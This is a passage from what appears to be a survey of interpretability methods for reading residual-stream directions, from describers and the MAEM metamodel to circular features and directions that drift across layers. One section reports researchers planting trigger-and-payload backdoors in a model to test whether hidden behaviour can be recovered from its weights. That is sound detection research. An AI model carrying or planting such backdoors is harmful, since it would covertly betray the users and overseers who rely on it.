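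Li and colleagues tested this on Patchscopes and on a describer trained with the original question set. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the input text, without the stream vectors, and asked it about six kinds of facts. It was right 64% of the time, the same as the trained describer and far above the 38% for Patchscopes. Ministral 8B scored 68% from the text alone, compared with 61% for the trained describer and 27% for Patchscopes. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the vectors. Answering from that reconstruction, a shortcut called text inversion, worked about as well as the trained describer on most kinds of facts.

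Text inversion recovers input text from the residual stream, so it counts as a kind of reading. But whoever ran the model already has that text and wants to know what the model computed from it.

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on made-up biographies. The target learned the facts, but both describers scored zero on all six attributes, such as a person's country and favourite food. After the describers had learned facts of the same kind, the trained describer averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. When the describers knew the facts and the target didn't, the averages were 27% and 37%. The target's knowledge therefore made no measurable difference, and the correct answers must have come from the describers' own knowledge or from guesses among the ten or fewer possible answers.

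However, the target's vectors may not have held these attributes in a form the describers could read, since a linear probe on the vectors averaged only 25%. The study also used only 8-billion-parameter models and didn't test activation oracles or NLAs.

The evidence on oracles is mixed. Asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when given the vectors of the last 50 tokens, which was higher than the same model scored when given the full text. But when Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on particular tasks, the oracles could match linear probes but never significantly beat them. One of their tests addresses text inversion directly by giving the oracle vectors from identical tokens that followed different contexts and checking whether its answers differ.

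### Writing text that reproduces a direction

De Schamphelaere and colleagues replace the description with an example. Their maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM, receives a direction and writes a text that should make the original model produce that direction. They built it from Qwen3.6-27B, the open model on which Nanda had replicated the J-lens results. The score of a text x for a direction v is

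s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, hₜ(x)),

where hₜ(x) is the original model's stream vector at token t in layer 42. The original model sees only the text and never receives v. The MAEM's own knowledge can therefore raise the score only by helping it find a text that puts the original model into a similar state.

Training had two stages, neither of which needed labels. The first used 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Half of the directions were stream vectors, each paired with the text that had produced it. The other half came from an SAE with 2 million entries, paired with the passages that activated each entry most. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the MAEM wrote eight texts per direction, and training reinforced those with the higher cosines.

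De Schamphelaere and colleagues evaluated the MAEM on stream vectors after subtracting the average stream vector from both vectors in each comparison, because a large shared component, like the rogue dimensions described earlier, would inflate every cosine. On 486 vectors from unseen web text, a single MAEM text had an average cosine of 0.76, and the best of eight had 0.82. The best passage from 10 million tokens of web text reached 0.57. The better of two NLA descriptions reached 0.61, although an NLA isn't trained for this score. The MAEM also wrote text for random directions, but the cosine averaged only 0.05.

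MAEM's advantage over searching real text shrinks as the collection grows. Each doubling of the collection raised the search's cosine by about 0.025. If that continued, a search of fewer than 2 billion tokens would match a single MAEM text. That is a small fraction of the trillions of tokens that language models train on, but it would still require running the model over every token searched.

A text can have a high cosine with a vector and still be about a different subject. One vector came from a sentence about the milk of different mothers, but the MAEM's best texts for it, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.88, were about the bacteria in different mothers' guts. Since 0.88² is about 0.77, even the highest of these cosines leaves nearly a quarter of the vector's squared length unaccounted for, and that remainder could easily include the difference between milk and guts.

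### Identifying concepts and activating features

De Schamphelaere and colleagues next tested directions whose concept was known. For each of 500 concepts, they computed a difference of means from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it. A language model judge then saw eight texts from each method and chose among ten candidate concepts, so guessing would score 10%. The J-lens gave a single word list instead, which a language model summarised for the judge.

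| Method | Text concepts (334) | Code concepts (128) | Maths concepts (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 69.5% | 42.1% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 67.2% | 50.0% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 48.4% | 23.7% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Real texts with the concept | 99.4% | 82.8% | 50.0% |

The MAEM's lead over the NLA on text concepts was not statistically significant. The low maths scores are partly due to the test, because the judge chose the right answer only half the time even when given real examples of the concept. Choosing among ten options is also much easier than naming a concept without options.

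Some failures occur because an example shows all of its properties at once without indicating which one the direction stands for. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 of the MAEM's texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge relied on that content.

The next test used 512 SAE features from a separate dictionary of 131,072 entries that was not used in training. At least one of eight texts activated the feature 89% of the time, but 6.5% of the features stayed inactive for all 64 texts. Activation is a weak test, since a feature only has to exceed a small threshold. In 78% of cases, the best of eight texts reached at least half the feature's highest activation in 10 million tokens of web text.

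Most failures involved rare features or ones that depend on a token's position in a structure. In a larger sample, eight texts failed to activate 57% of the features for particular whitespace positions and 40% of those for formatted digits, but only 1.6% of the features about topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone doesn't determine the context in which such a feature is active. If so, other describers that start from a single direction should fail on the same features.

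The success rate also depends on the dictionary. On held-out features from the 2-million-entry SAE, it averaged only about 46% with eight texts, even though the MAEM had trained on other entries from that dictionary. The 89% figure is for one set of directions, although the paper's title refers to "any residual stream direction".

### Recovering a planted secret

A fair test of discovery needs hidden behavior that was deliberately planted in the model. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 48 backdoors, each a small change to one layer that makes the model produce certain words (the payload) after a trigger. For example, one backdoor responds to "Norway" with "rage, hate, destroy". Each backdoor has a read direction, whose dot product with the layer's input determines how strongly the backdoor acts, and a write direction, which approximates what it adds to the residual stream. The MAEM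 came from the unmodified model and received only these directions.

For the 32 backdoors with an ordinary word as the trigger, 69% of the MAEM's texts for the read direction named that trigger. This figure is an upper bound, because the scoring used the known trigger to choose the direction's sign. Reversing both directions leaves a backdoor unchanged, so the right sign can't be determined from its weights. Counting texts for both signs, the rate was 35%. Corpus search, with the sign chosen the same way, reached 49% on half of these backdoors.

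The other 16 backdoors had three-digit codes as triggers. None of the MAEM's 512 texts for their read directions named the right code, but about a quarter contained some number, so the texts sometimes reflected the direction's connection to numbers.

The MAEM was much better at finding payloads. For word triggers, its texts for the write direction named the payload 85% of the time, compared with 2% for corpus search. For numeric codes, they named it 21% of the time. These results are the best evidence against the objection that a describer only reports its own knowledge. A describer could not guess "rage, hate, destroy" from general knowledge about Norway, and at most 2% of the texts named the payload of a control backdoor. Random directions produced no payloads.

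Even a planted direction can carry more than its intended meaning. The texts for the word-trigger read directions also mentioned the payload 20% of the time. For a backdoor that links "lighthouse" to volcanoes, one text described "eruptions of lava from the lighthouse". Training had apparently mixed some of the payload into the direction meant to detect only the trigger.

### What running the text through the model confirms

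Anyone can check a MAEM text by running the original model on it and measuring the cosine. This confirms that the text produces a similar stream vector, but it doesn't confirm each thing the text mentions.

One prompt calls for the capital of the largest island nation without naming Indonesia. Seven of the MAEM's eight texts named Indonesia, while the NLA's named Australia or New Zealand. The cosines ranged from 0.36 to 0.42 for the MAEM and from 0.24 to 0.45 for the NLA, so a reader could not use them to tell the right country from the wrong ones. In the MAEM's texts, the cosine peaked at the final "at", where the name of the capital would follow, and was near zero at the word "Indonesia". On a similar question about Brazil, the NLA named Brazil every time, while the MAEM wrote "Jamaica" in seven of eight texts.

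For example, suppose a vector has 3 units for being a quiz question and 1 unit for Indonesia, along perpendicular directions. A quiz question with 1 unit for Australia instead has a cosine similarity of 9/10 with this vector, while a story with 3 units for being a story and 1 unit for Indonesia has only 1/10. Choosing the text with the highest cosine similarity would therefore favour the wrong country.

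The MAEM may also have solved the riddle itself, since it began as a copy of the same model and could work out Indonesia from a vector that holds only the clue. In a test on 92 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the MAEM named the step in at least one of eight texts for 50% of the questions, and the NLA did so for 81.5%. The J-lens identified the step for 20.7% at the same layer and 41.3% with eight layers pooled. The J-lens is a fixed linear map and cannot solve riddles, so the other two may have scored higher because of their own reasoning as well as better reading of the vector.

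The check can also reject a correct answer. For the write directions of the word-trigger backdoors, the best of the MAEM's 16 texts had an average cosine of 0.066, about the same as the 0.065 that corpus search reached for random directions. Discarding texts with low cosines would have removed the ones that named the payload 85% of the time. The forward pass removes the need for a judge during training, but confirming that a particular word is right still requires other evidence.

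### Meaning and use

Text that activates a direction strongly shows only one end of its range. In the earlier example, a French football report has the largest projection on the direction halfway between "French" and "football". Eight texts written to maximise the score would therefore probably all be French football reports, and a reader would conclude that the direction has a single meaning. But French recipes and English football reports each have half that projection, which the reader would find only by also looking at texts with middling and low projections.

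To measure how much such texts miss, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model label each SAE feature from 16 MAEM texts, then tested the labels on new passages. The labels picked out only 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for labels based on real passages. One feature responded to reports of many kinds of scientific findings, but the MAEM's top texts were all about an analysis identifying known compounds, so the label was too narrow. The test somewhat favours labels based on real passages, because the new passages came from the same kind of text. Choosing more varied MAEM texts barely helped.

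The cosine also doesn't measure whether the model uses a direction. It depends only on the stream at layer 42, so it would be the same if no later layer used the direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested the concept vectors by adding each one to the stream at every position while the model wrote from an empty prompt. The judge identified 85.6% of the text concepts from eight of the outputs. This required adding a vector as long as a typical stream vector. At a quarter of that length, the judge identified only 31%. The directions can therefore steer the model, but the effect of adding such a large vector is weak evidence that the model normally uses them.

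## Checking for content that no single direction carries

Probes, lenses and dictionaries mostly test one direction at a time, so they can miss content that is represented only by two or more directions combined. Suppose a model places the days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0. Tuesday is at 51.4 degrees and Sunday is at −51.4 degrees. Both project to 0.62 on the Monday axis, so a reading along that axis can't distinguish them. On the perpendicular axis, Tuesday is at 0.78 and Sunday is at −0.78. Each day has a unique pair of coordinates on the two axes.

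Some axes give each day a different number. If the Monday axis is turned 12.9 degrees towards Tuesday, the seven projections run from 0.97 down to −0.97, but they put the days out of calendar order: Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. The closest projections are only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 for the closest days in the plane, so a little noise would mix them up. Each day also has a direction that picks it out, since only Monday projects above 0.7 on the Monday axis. The circle can therefore be described as a single two-dimensional feature or as seven ordinary directions in the same plane, and the choice depends on how the model uses the points.

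### Finding circles in a dictionary

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that no single direction carries. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, because rebuilding it from only two would keep both active at almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore grouped the SAE's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the stream vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the axes where they varied most. In GPT-2, one group contained the days of the week, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral they found the days and the months. The first axis usually corresponded to how strongly the group was active, so the full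 shape is closer to a cone.

Two unrelated features also produce a cloud of points in a plane, so the plots alone don't establish a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that are either statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds with a direction each an example of the second. Because real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, they measured two scores:

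- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes them independent.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

An irreducible feature should score high on the first measure and low on the second. In a ranking of 1,000 groups by a combination of the two, the days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

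Both a ring and seven separate points would pass the two tests. If the days were equally common and lay exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon, a narrow band could hold at most two of them, or 29% of the points, and one coordinate would give most of the information about the other. The tests therefore support treating the plane as a two-dimensional feature, but they don't show that the model treats it as a continuous ring. The number of such features is also unknown, because Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret and didn't know why.

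"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" also tests whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it has both circles, so having a circle isn't enough for this arithmetic. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the day or month in the question to another position on its circle and set the rest of that token's vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they tried positions elsewhere in the circle's plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. Because everything else was averaged out, the circle was the only source of the day or month at that token. The experiment therefore shows that the circle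 is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it alone.

### Calculating without the calendar circle

Small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic calculate with circles. If the days of the week lie on a circle, for example, adding three days is three sevenths of a full turn. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions this way. They used distributed alignment search to find subspaces of several dimensions. At the last token of a question such as "what is six months after August?", they could change the month and the number separately until the MLP in layer 18, and could change the result after it. They could not reliably find a calendar circle at that token until layers 22 to 25, so the model had combined the month and the number before the circle appeared.

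Feucht and colleagues patched the result into ordinary addition prompts to find out what form it took. The result for six months after August made the model answer 14, because August is the eighth month and 8 + 6 = 14. Two month questions with the answer March, one with the sum 3 and the other with the sum 15, gave different numbers. Over 60% of these patches produced the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, and none produced a month. Patching the result of 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer "February", and such patches worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. The model seems to add the numbers first and then convert the sum into a month.

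This is consistent with the earlier interventions, because moving August along the circle changes which month the later layers receive, whatever they then do with it. The addition also uses circles, but with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. On the period-10 circle, 14 and 24 share a position because both end in 4, while on the period-20 circle they are on opposite sides. Only 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2%, perform most of this computation. Deleting them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. So the model computes with two-dimensional codes, but an observer who looked for circles that match the calendar would have picked the wrong ones. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and steering it along the number circles required making the circles ten times their usual size, which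 suggests that other components also matter.

Why would a model have a month circle that it doesn't use for addition? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from word counts. How often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on how many months apart they are. In a table of such values, each row is the previous one shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. Word embedding models like word2vec learn the strongest eigenvectors of a table of this kind. For month number m, the strongest pair is

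(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

which is a circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples. The predicted shape matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia as well as the internal vectors of a large language model.

The circle still appeared when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that named two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. Word2vec does no calendar arithmetic, so finding a circle is evidence about the statistics of text, not about how a model computes.

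### Seven states or a ring

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's Monday vector towards Sunday, while "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the space between two days represents the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's vector halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move along an early-to-late direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model has a separate, much more effective direction for time of day.

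The space between days might also represent uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Adding half of each day's vector would give a vector midway between them, 25.7 degrees from each, with 90% of the usual length. Gupta and colleagues found that the vectors stayed near one of the two days and moved 21–27% closer to the centre when both were equally likely. The angle therefore indicates a day, and the distance from the centre indicates something like confidence, which fits neither a continuous ring nor a simple mixture of two days.

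When Gupta and colleagues moved a vector steadily around the ring of days at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Wurgaft and others had found smooth changes, but they steered at a late layer, where less computation remains to turn a gradual change into a step. These regions of low sensitivity around the seven days also extended outwards like spokes. Part of this pattern came from the scores for the weekday words, though a weaker version remained without them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the vectors that a model normally produces.

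Their better evidence comes from web text. They took passages ending in a weekday, substituted each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The results formed seven clusters with little between them. The days' representations share a plane, but the model seems to use only seven places in it. Because there are only seven days, this is weak evidence about continuous quantities.

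### Counting along a curve

Character counts take many more values, and they provide better evidence that a model computes with a curve. To break lines at a fixed width, a model must track how many characters the current line has. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these averages, whereas a straight line would need only one and 150 independent directions would need far more than six. A linear probe after layer 1 still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which would normally be taken as proof of a "line length" direction.

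The model uses this subspace. Replacing only the six-dimensional part with its average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting that part greatly affected the model's predictions only where a line break came next.

One reason for the curve is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. If each varied along a single direction, an attention head's dot product would amount to multiplying them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, and so would a count of 50 and a width of 42, although only the first line still has room. If both instead lie on a circle, with 2 degrees per character, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. A head that adds 16 degrees to every count's angle gets its largest dot product when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the width.

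Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between vectors for counts and widths was at most about 0.25. After the heads transformed the vectors, it reached nearly 1 for counts slightly below the width. Several heads used different offsets, because a single head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

The other reason is precision. If 150 distinguishable values lay on one line, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long, and normalisation would remove much of the difference in length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length.

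A more general explanation, from *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), is that a curve lets a linear readout compute more functions. Suppose a model stores a number z between 0 and 10 along a line. Any linear readout then rises or falls steadily with z, so none can peak at 5. If the model stores (z, z²) instead, the weights (10, −1) give 10z − z², which peaks at 25 when z = 5 and is 0 at both ends. With this one extra dimension, a later layer can linearly read out any quadratic function of z.

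Modell and colleagues also ask whether distances along a curve mean anything. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order. Distances along it match differences in log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, rather than the number of years between them. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are almost five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. The scale is plausible because GPT-2 came out in 2019, but they chose it after the number of years had failed to fit, so it needs a test on other models or other periods. Their examples of colours and dates come from a text embedding model and aren't evidence about a residual stream.

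A dictionary splits such a curve into several separate entries. Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count through ten dictionary entries, including one active at about 35–55 characters and another at 45–65. Each has an accurate label, and together they reconstruct the curve closely. But the ten labels don't reveal the turning operation, and the researchers had to know to look for character count before they could describe the curve directly. An encoding like this might also explain why the Jacobian lens showed no numbers while Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke lines, although nobody has shown that the two models count in the same way.

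### Probabilities as positions

A model may also need to represent a whole set of probabilities. Suppose a hidden process is equally likely to be in state A, B or C, and it produces a token that A produces 80% of the time and B and C each produce 10% of the time. An ideal observer who sees this token assigns the states probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Because the three probabilities always sum to one, this belief state is a point in a triangle, and specifying it takes two coordinates.

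In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the output of such processes. For one process, the belief states should in theory form a fractal pattern. The researchers found a linear projection of the final residual stream onto a plane that closely reproduced this pattern. They had trained the model to predict tokens, without giving it the hidden states.

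Each of the three probabilities is still readable along a single direction, but no single direction contains the full belief, which the observer needs to update correctly after the next token. The projection shows that the belief can be decoded, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. The processes are also far simpler than language, where nobody knows the true hidden states to compare with.

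### Content stored in size

Circles, curves and belief states use several directions. Another kind of code reuses the same direction and stores different content at different sizes. Suppose a network has to remember two tokens, each either + or −, and stores the first as ±10 and the second as ±1 on the same line. The four possible sums are:

| First token | Second token | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
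| + | + | 11 |
| + | − | 9 |
| − | + | −9 |
| − | − | −11 |

A reader can tell the first token from the sign, but no single threshold gives the second, because its values alternate along the line. To find the second token, the reader must work out the first, subtract its 10 or −10, and then read what is left.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found "onion" codes of this kind in recurrent networks, not in transformers. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to memorise a sequence and repeat it. A GRU reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single vector. Networks with vectors of 48 or 64 entries learned only the onion code. Those with 128 or more gave each position in the sequence its own linear subspace, although their codes were also compatible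 with an onion mechanism.

The GRU results show that gradient descent can find a code that linear methods miss, at least when space is limited. A transformer has less need for such a code in this task, because it keeps a separate stream for every token and attention can retrieve information from earlier ones. It is not known whether transformers use magnitude codes for anything else, and results from a GRU can't settle that.

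### A broader linear hypothesis

Circles and curves fit the view, which Yao and colleagues defend, that a linear feature may span more than one dimension, and Engels and colleagues accept it for their circles. Modell and colleagues write the broader hypothesis as

h = Σ ρ_f v_f, summed over the features f present in the text,

where ρ_f is the strength of a feature and v_f is a vector of length 1 in that feature's own subspace. In the original hypothesis v_f is always the same, whereas here it can move within the subspace as the value of the feature changes. For weekdays, v_f would give the day and ρ_f how strongly the vector represents it.

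Chris Olah discussed the same question in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection that his team asked readers to treat as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Gurnee and colleagues, who cite the note, explain that every feature has a magnitude, so a simple feature is a ray from the origin and a curved feature is a curve together with all its scaled copies. They and Engels and colleagues don't disagree about the geometry, but they count different things. Gurnee and colleagues call the character count one-dimensional because a single number gives the position along the curve, while Engels and colleagues call a circle two-dimensional because it spans a plane.

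The broader hypothesis still requires that scaling a feature change its strength but not its content, which rules out an onion code, where size is part of the content. But the hypothesis becomes empty if the subspaces can be any size, because every vector lies in the whole stream. A claim about a multidimensional feature therefore needs to state the dimension and compare it with the number of values. Any seven points fit in a six-dimensional flat space, so finding the days of the week in six dimensions would be uninformative. Finding them in two dimensions is more informative, as is finding most of the variation among 150 character counts in six.

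These examples refute the idea that every feature is a single direction, but they don't show that most features take some other form. Researchers have mainly examined calendars, numbers and positions, which they already knew to have an order or a cycle.

### When the map is too flexible

Allowing any map from the stream to the variables of a proposed algorithm, to catch content that linear methods might miss, is too permissive. The usual standard, causal abstraction, requires that changing a variable in the network has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently powerful map can match any neural network to any algorithm by this standard.

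The weekday task illustrates why. Suppose a model answers all 49 questions correctly and has a different vector for each. One researcher claims that it turns a circle, another that it adds decimal numbers, and a third that it looks up the answer in a table. Each algorithm assigns some intermediate values to each question, and a flexible map can pair the 49 vectors with those values. To change a value, the researcher uses the map to decode the vector, edits the value and encodes the result as a vector that leads to the predicted answer. All three theories can fit perfectly, even though they contradict one another, because the map can produce the fit whichever algorithm the model uses.

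Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but doing so assumes what the linear hypothesis is supposed to establish. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because without the restriction there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. A milder form of the objection applies to linear subspaces, since enlarging the subspace can only make patching easier. Feucht and colleagues usually got their best results with the largest subspaces they tried. For weekdays, these had eight dimensions, which is more than seven unrelated points require. On their own, those results are therefore weak evidence about geometry.

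Their patches between tasks are much harder to explain as a product of fitting, because we wouldn't expect a codebook fitted to one set of questions to make correct predictions about another. They learned the subspaces for months and for addition separately, and never trained either to turn "six months after August" into 14. Probes trained only on addition also steered the answers about months, weekdays and hours.

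## Checking whether a direction keeps its meaning across layers and contexts

Researchers usually find a direction at one layer, using one kind of text, and then speak of "the French direction" as if it were the same everywhere, but its meaning may change across layers and contexts. Although layers only add to the stream, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding the opposite. A model can also store the same fact along different directions depending on what the text is discussing.

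### Writing and erasing

Suppose an early attention head writes 2 along a direction that raises the score of "bottom", and a later head writes −1.8 along it, so that 0.2 remains. Direct logit attribution, which splits the final score among the components, credits the early head with 2 and the later one with −1.8. Both shares are exact, but the early head's share can overstate its effect on the final score. If the later head always cancels 90% of what the early head writes, removing the early head lowers the score by only 0.2. A probe with a threshold of 1 would detect the signal between the two heads and miss it after the later one.

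Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model whose stream has 512 dimensions. To track how much of a component's output b is present in the stream a, they computed the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖².

In the example above, this ratio falls from 1 to 0.1. For one head in the model's first layer, it stayed close to 1 until the third layer's attention heads reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads together canceled a median of 90.7% of the first head's output. When the researchers hid that output from the values that these heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to what the first head had written.

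Attribution gave misleading results for this head. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it credited the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". This result stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head can't have been using the sentence. They chose this prompt and three others because the predicted words matched the head's output, so the prompts show that attribution can mislead but not how often. The study covers only one head in one small model and doesn't test whether later layers reuse the cleared direction for something else, which would change the direction's meaning.

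A signal can also fade without being cancelled, because the stream's average length grows with depth, as Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. If a component's length stays at 2 while the stream's grows from 10 to 40, its relative size falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The direction may still have the same meaning, but later layers receive a weaker signal after normalisation. A steering strength that works at one layer may therefore be too weak at a later one.

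### Following features between layers

In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) tested how well features survive across layers in Gemma 2 2B. They fitted linear maps that predict a token's stream vector from its vector at an earlier layer, then projected the true and predicted vectors onto the directions of an SAE at the later layer. For each direction they computed R², the share of the variation in the true projection that the prediction explains. With layer 10 as the target, many directions scored above 0.95 when the map spanned one or four layers. Scores fell as the maps spanned more layers and were generally lower with layer 20 as the target.

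A high R² shows only that some direction at the earlier layer predicts the later projection. The feature may have changed direction, since the map can turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). R² can also be high when a later layer computed the feature from scratch, if the earlier vector contained a good correlate of it. A low R² is ambiguous too, because the map takes in only one token's vector, so anything that attention brings from other tokens lowers the score.

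Szablewski and Masiak also estimated how many of the stream's 2,304 dimensions take part in linear transport. They got 2,198 (95%) across one layer, 1,453 (63%) across seven and 1,291 (56%) across ten. These are percentages of dimensions, not of features that survive. The formula is the participation ratio that Guda used, applied to squared correlations between the two layers, so the result doesn't depend on their overall strength. If all 2,304 correlations were equally weak, it would still be 2,304.

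Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on the vectors from every layer, mostly in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so each entry in its dictionary has the same direction at every layer. They expected entries to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones. Across 10 million tokens, many entries were active at several layers, but for any one token they were much more likely to be active at a single layer.

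To measure this, they computed the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by the entry's activation there. Suppose an entry is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another. The variance is 0 for each token alone but 9 for the two together. In the real models, it was about 100 times as large over many tokens as for a single token. The same direction can therefore be active at different layers in different texts, but for any one token it is usually active over only a few layers.

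A dictionary entry can stop activating at later layers even if the model hasn't erased the component it represents. Each vector could activate only 32 entries, so a component that stayed in the stream unchanged would drop out once later layers had written 32 larger ones. An entry in a shared dictionary also stops matching a feature if the feature's direction changes too much between layers. The researchers tried to correct for changing directions by first passing the vectors through a tuned lens, which made little difference. Entries were active at more layers in larger models. *fmxcoders* (2026) cites analyses of separate SAEs for each layer that found nearly identical directions over many consecutive layers.

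A crosscoder is a dictionary that lets directions turn. Each entry has one strength z for all layers together but a separate direction d at every layer, so the reconstruction at layer l is

ĥₗ = z₁d₁,ₗ + z₂d₂,ₗ + … + bₗ.

A feature that lies along (1, 0) at layer 5 and along (0, 1) at layer 15 can then be a single entry. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Lindsey and others in which some entries had large directions at most layers that drifted with depth. Several layers may build such a feature together, or one layer may form it and later ones amplify it.

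How many layers an entry spans also depends on how the crosscoder is trained. According to *fmxcoders*, standard crosscoders fail to learn features that span many layers. The paper's version randomly hides layers during training, which penalises entries that rely on just one. Its entries span more layers, but the training favours that result, so they don't show what share of the model's features persists across layers. None of these methods gives a share that is independent of such choices. It is safest to test a direction again at every layer where someone wants to use it, since even the J-lens, which has a separate map for each layer, gave readable words only in a middle band of layers.

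### After further training

Nabi fitted new directions at each of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers to separate maths problems from trivia questions. The difference of means had an AUC of about 0.992 at the first layer and 1.00 from about layer 18. The distinction is therefore readable throughout the network, but this doesn't show that the same direction works at every layer. Even within a layer, more than one direction could work. Near layer 15, the difference of means and the weights of a trained probe both separated the groups almost perfectly, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.75, compared with about 0.99 at the first layer.

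Nabi then compared this model with a public version that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning on school maths problems. The best AUC was still 1.00, but the cosine between the old and new differences of means averaged 0.45 across layers, with a minimum of 0.17. The vectors for the same questions had also moved, and at the last layer their average cosine with the originals was 0.49. Nabi concludes that the training preserved the information but changed its geometry.

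With a cosine of 0.45, the old and new directions are still clearly related, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. In the new model, the averages of the two groups would still be 45% as far apart along the old direction as along the new one, which may be enough to classify nearly every question. Testing this would require applying the old direction to the new model's vectors instead of fitting another. Nabi also acknowledges that there was no comparison with unrelated directions, so the whole stream may have rotated too.

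### Within a conversation

A direction can also stop working as expected while the weights stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each of the two possible answers already filled in. A probe on the stream at the answer token learned to separate true answers from false ones. For each set of questions, they added up the differences between the probe's scores φ:

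margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)].

If the margin is negative, the probe generally ranks the false answers above the true ones.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of wrong answers. The probe's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. The probe may therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, they trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelling every answer by whether it was actually true.

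The new direction reversed too, but only on some subjects. The researchers replayed one conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and another in which it teaches the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards the margin was still positive for general science questions but negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on chakra questions, but only to 95% on general questions. The consciousness conversation is less clear evidence because people disagree about the answers to some of the questions on that topic.

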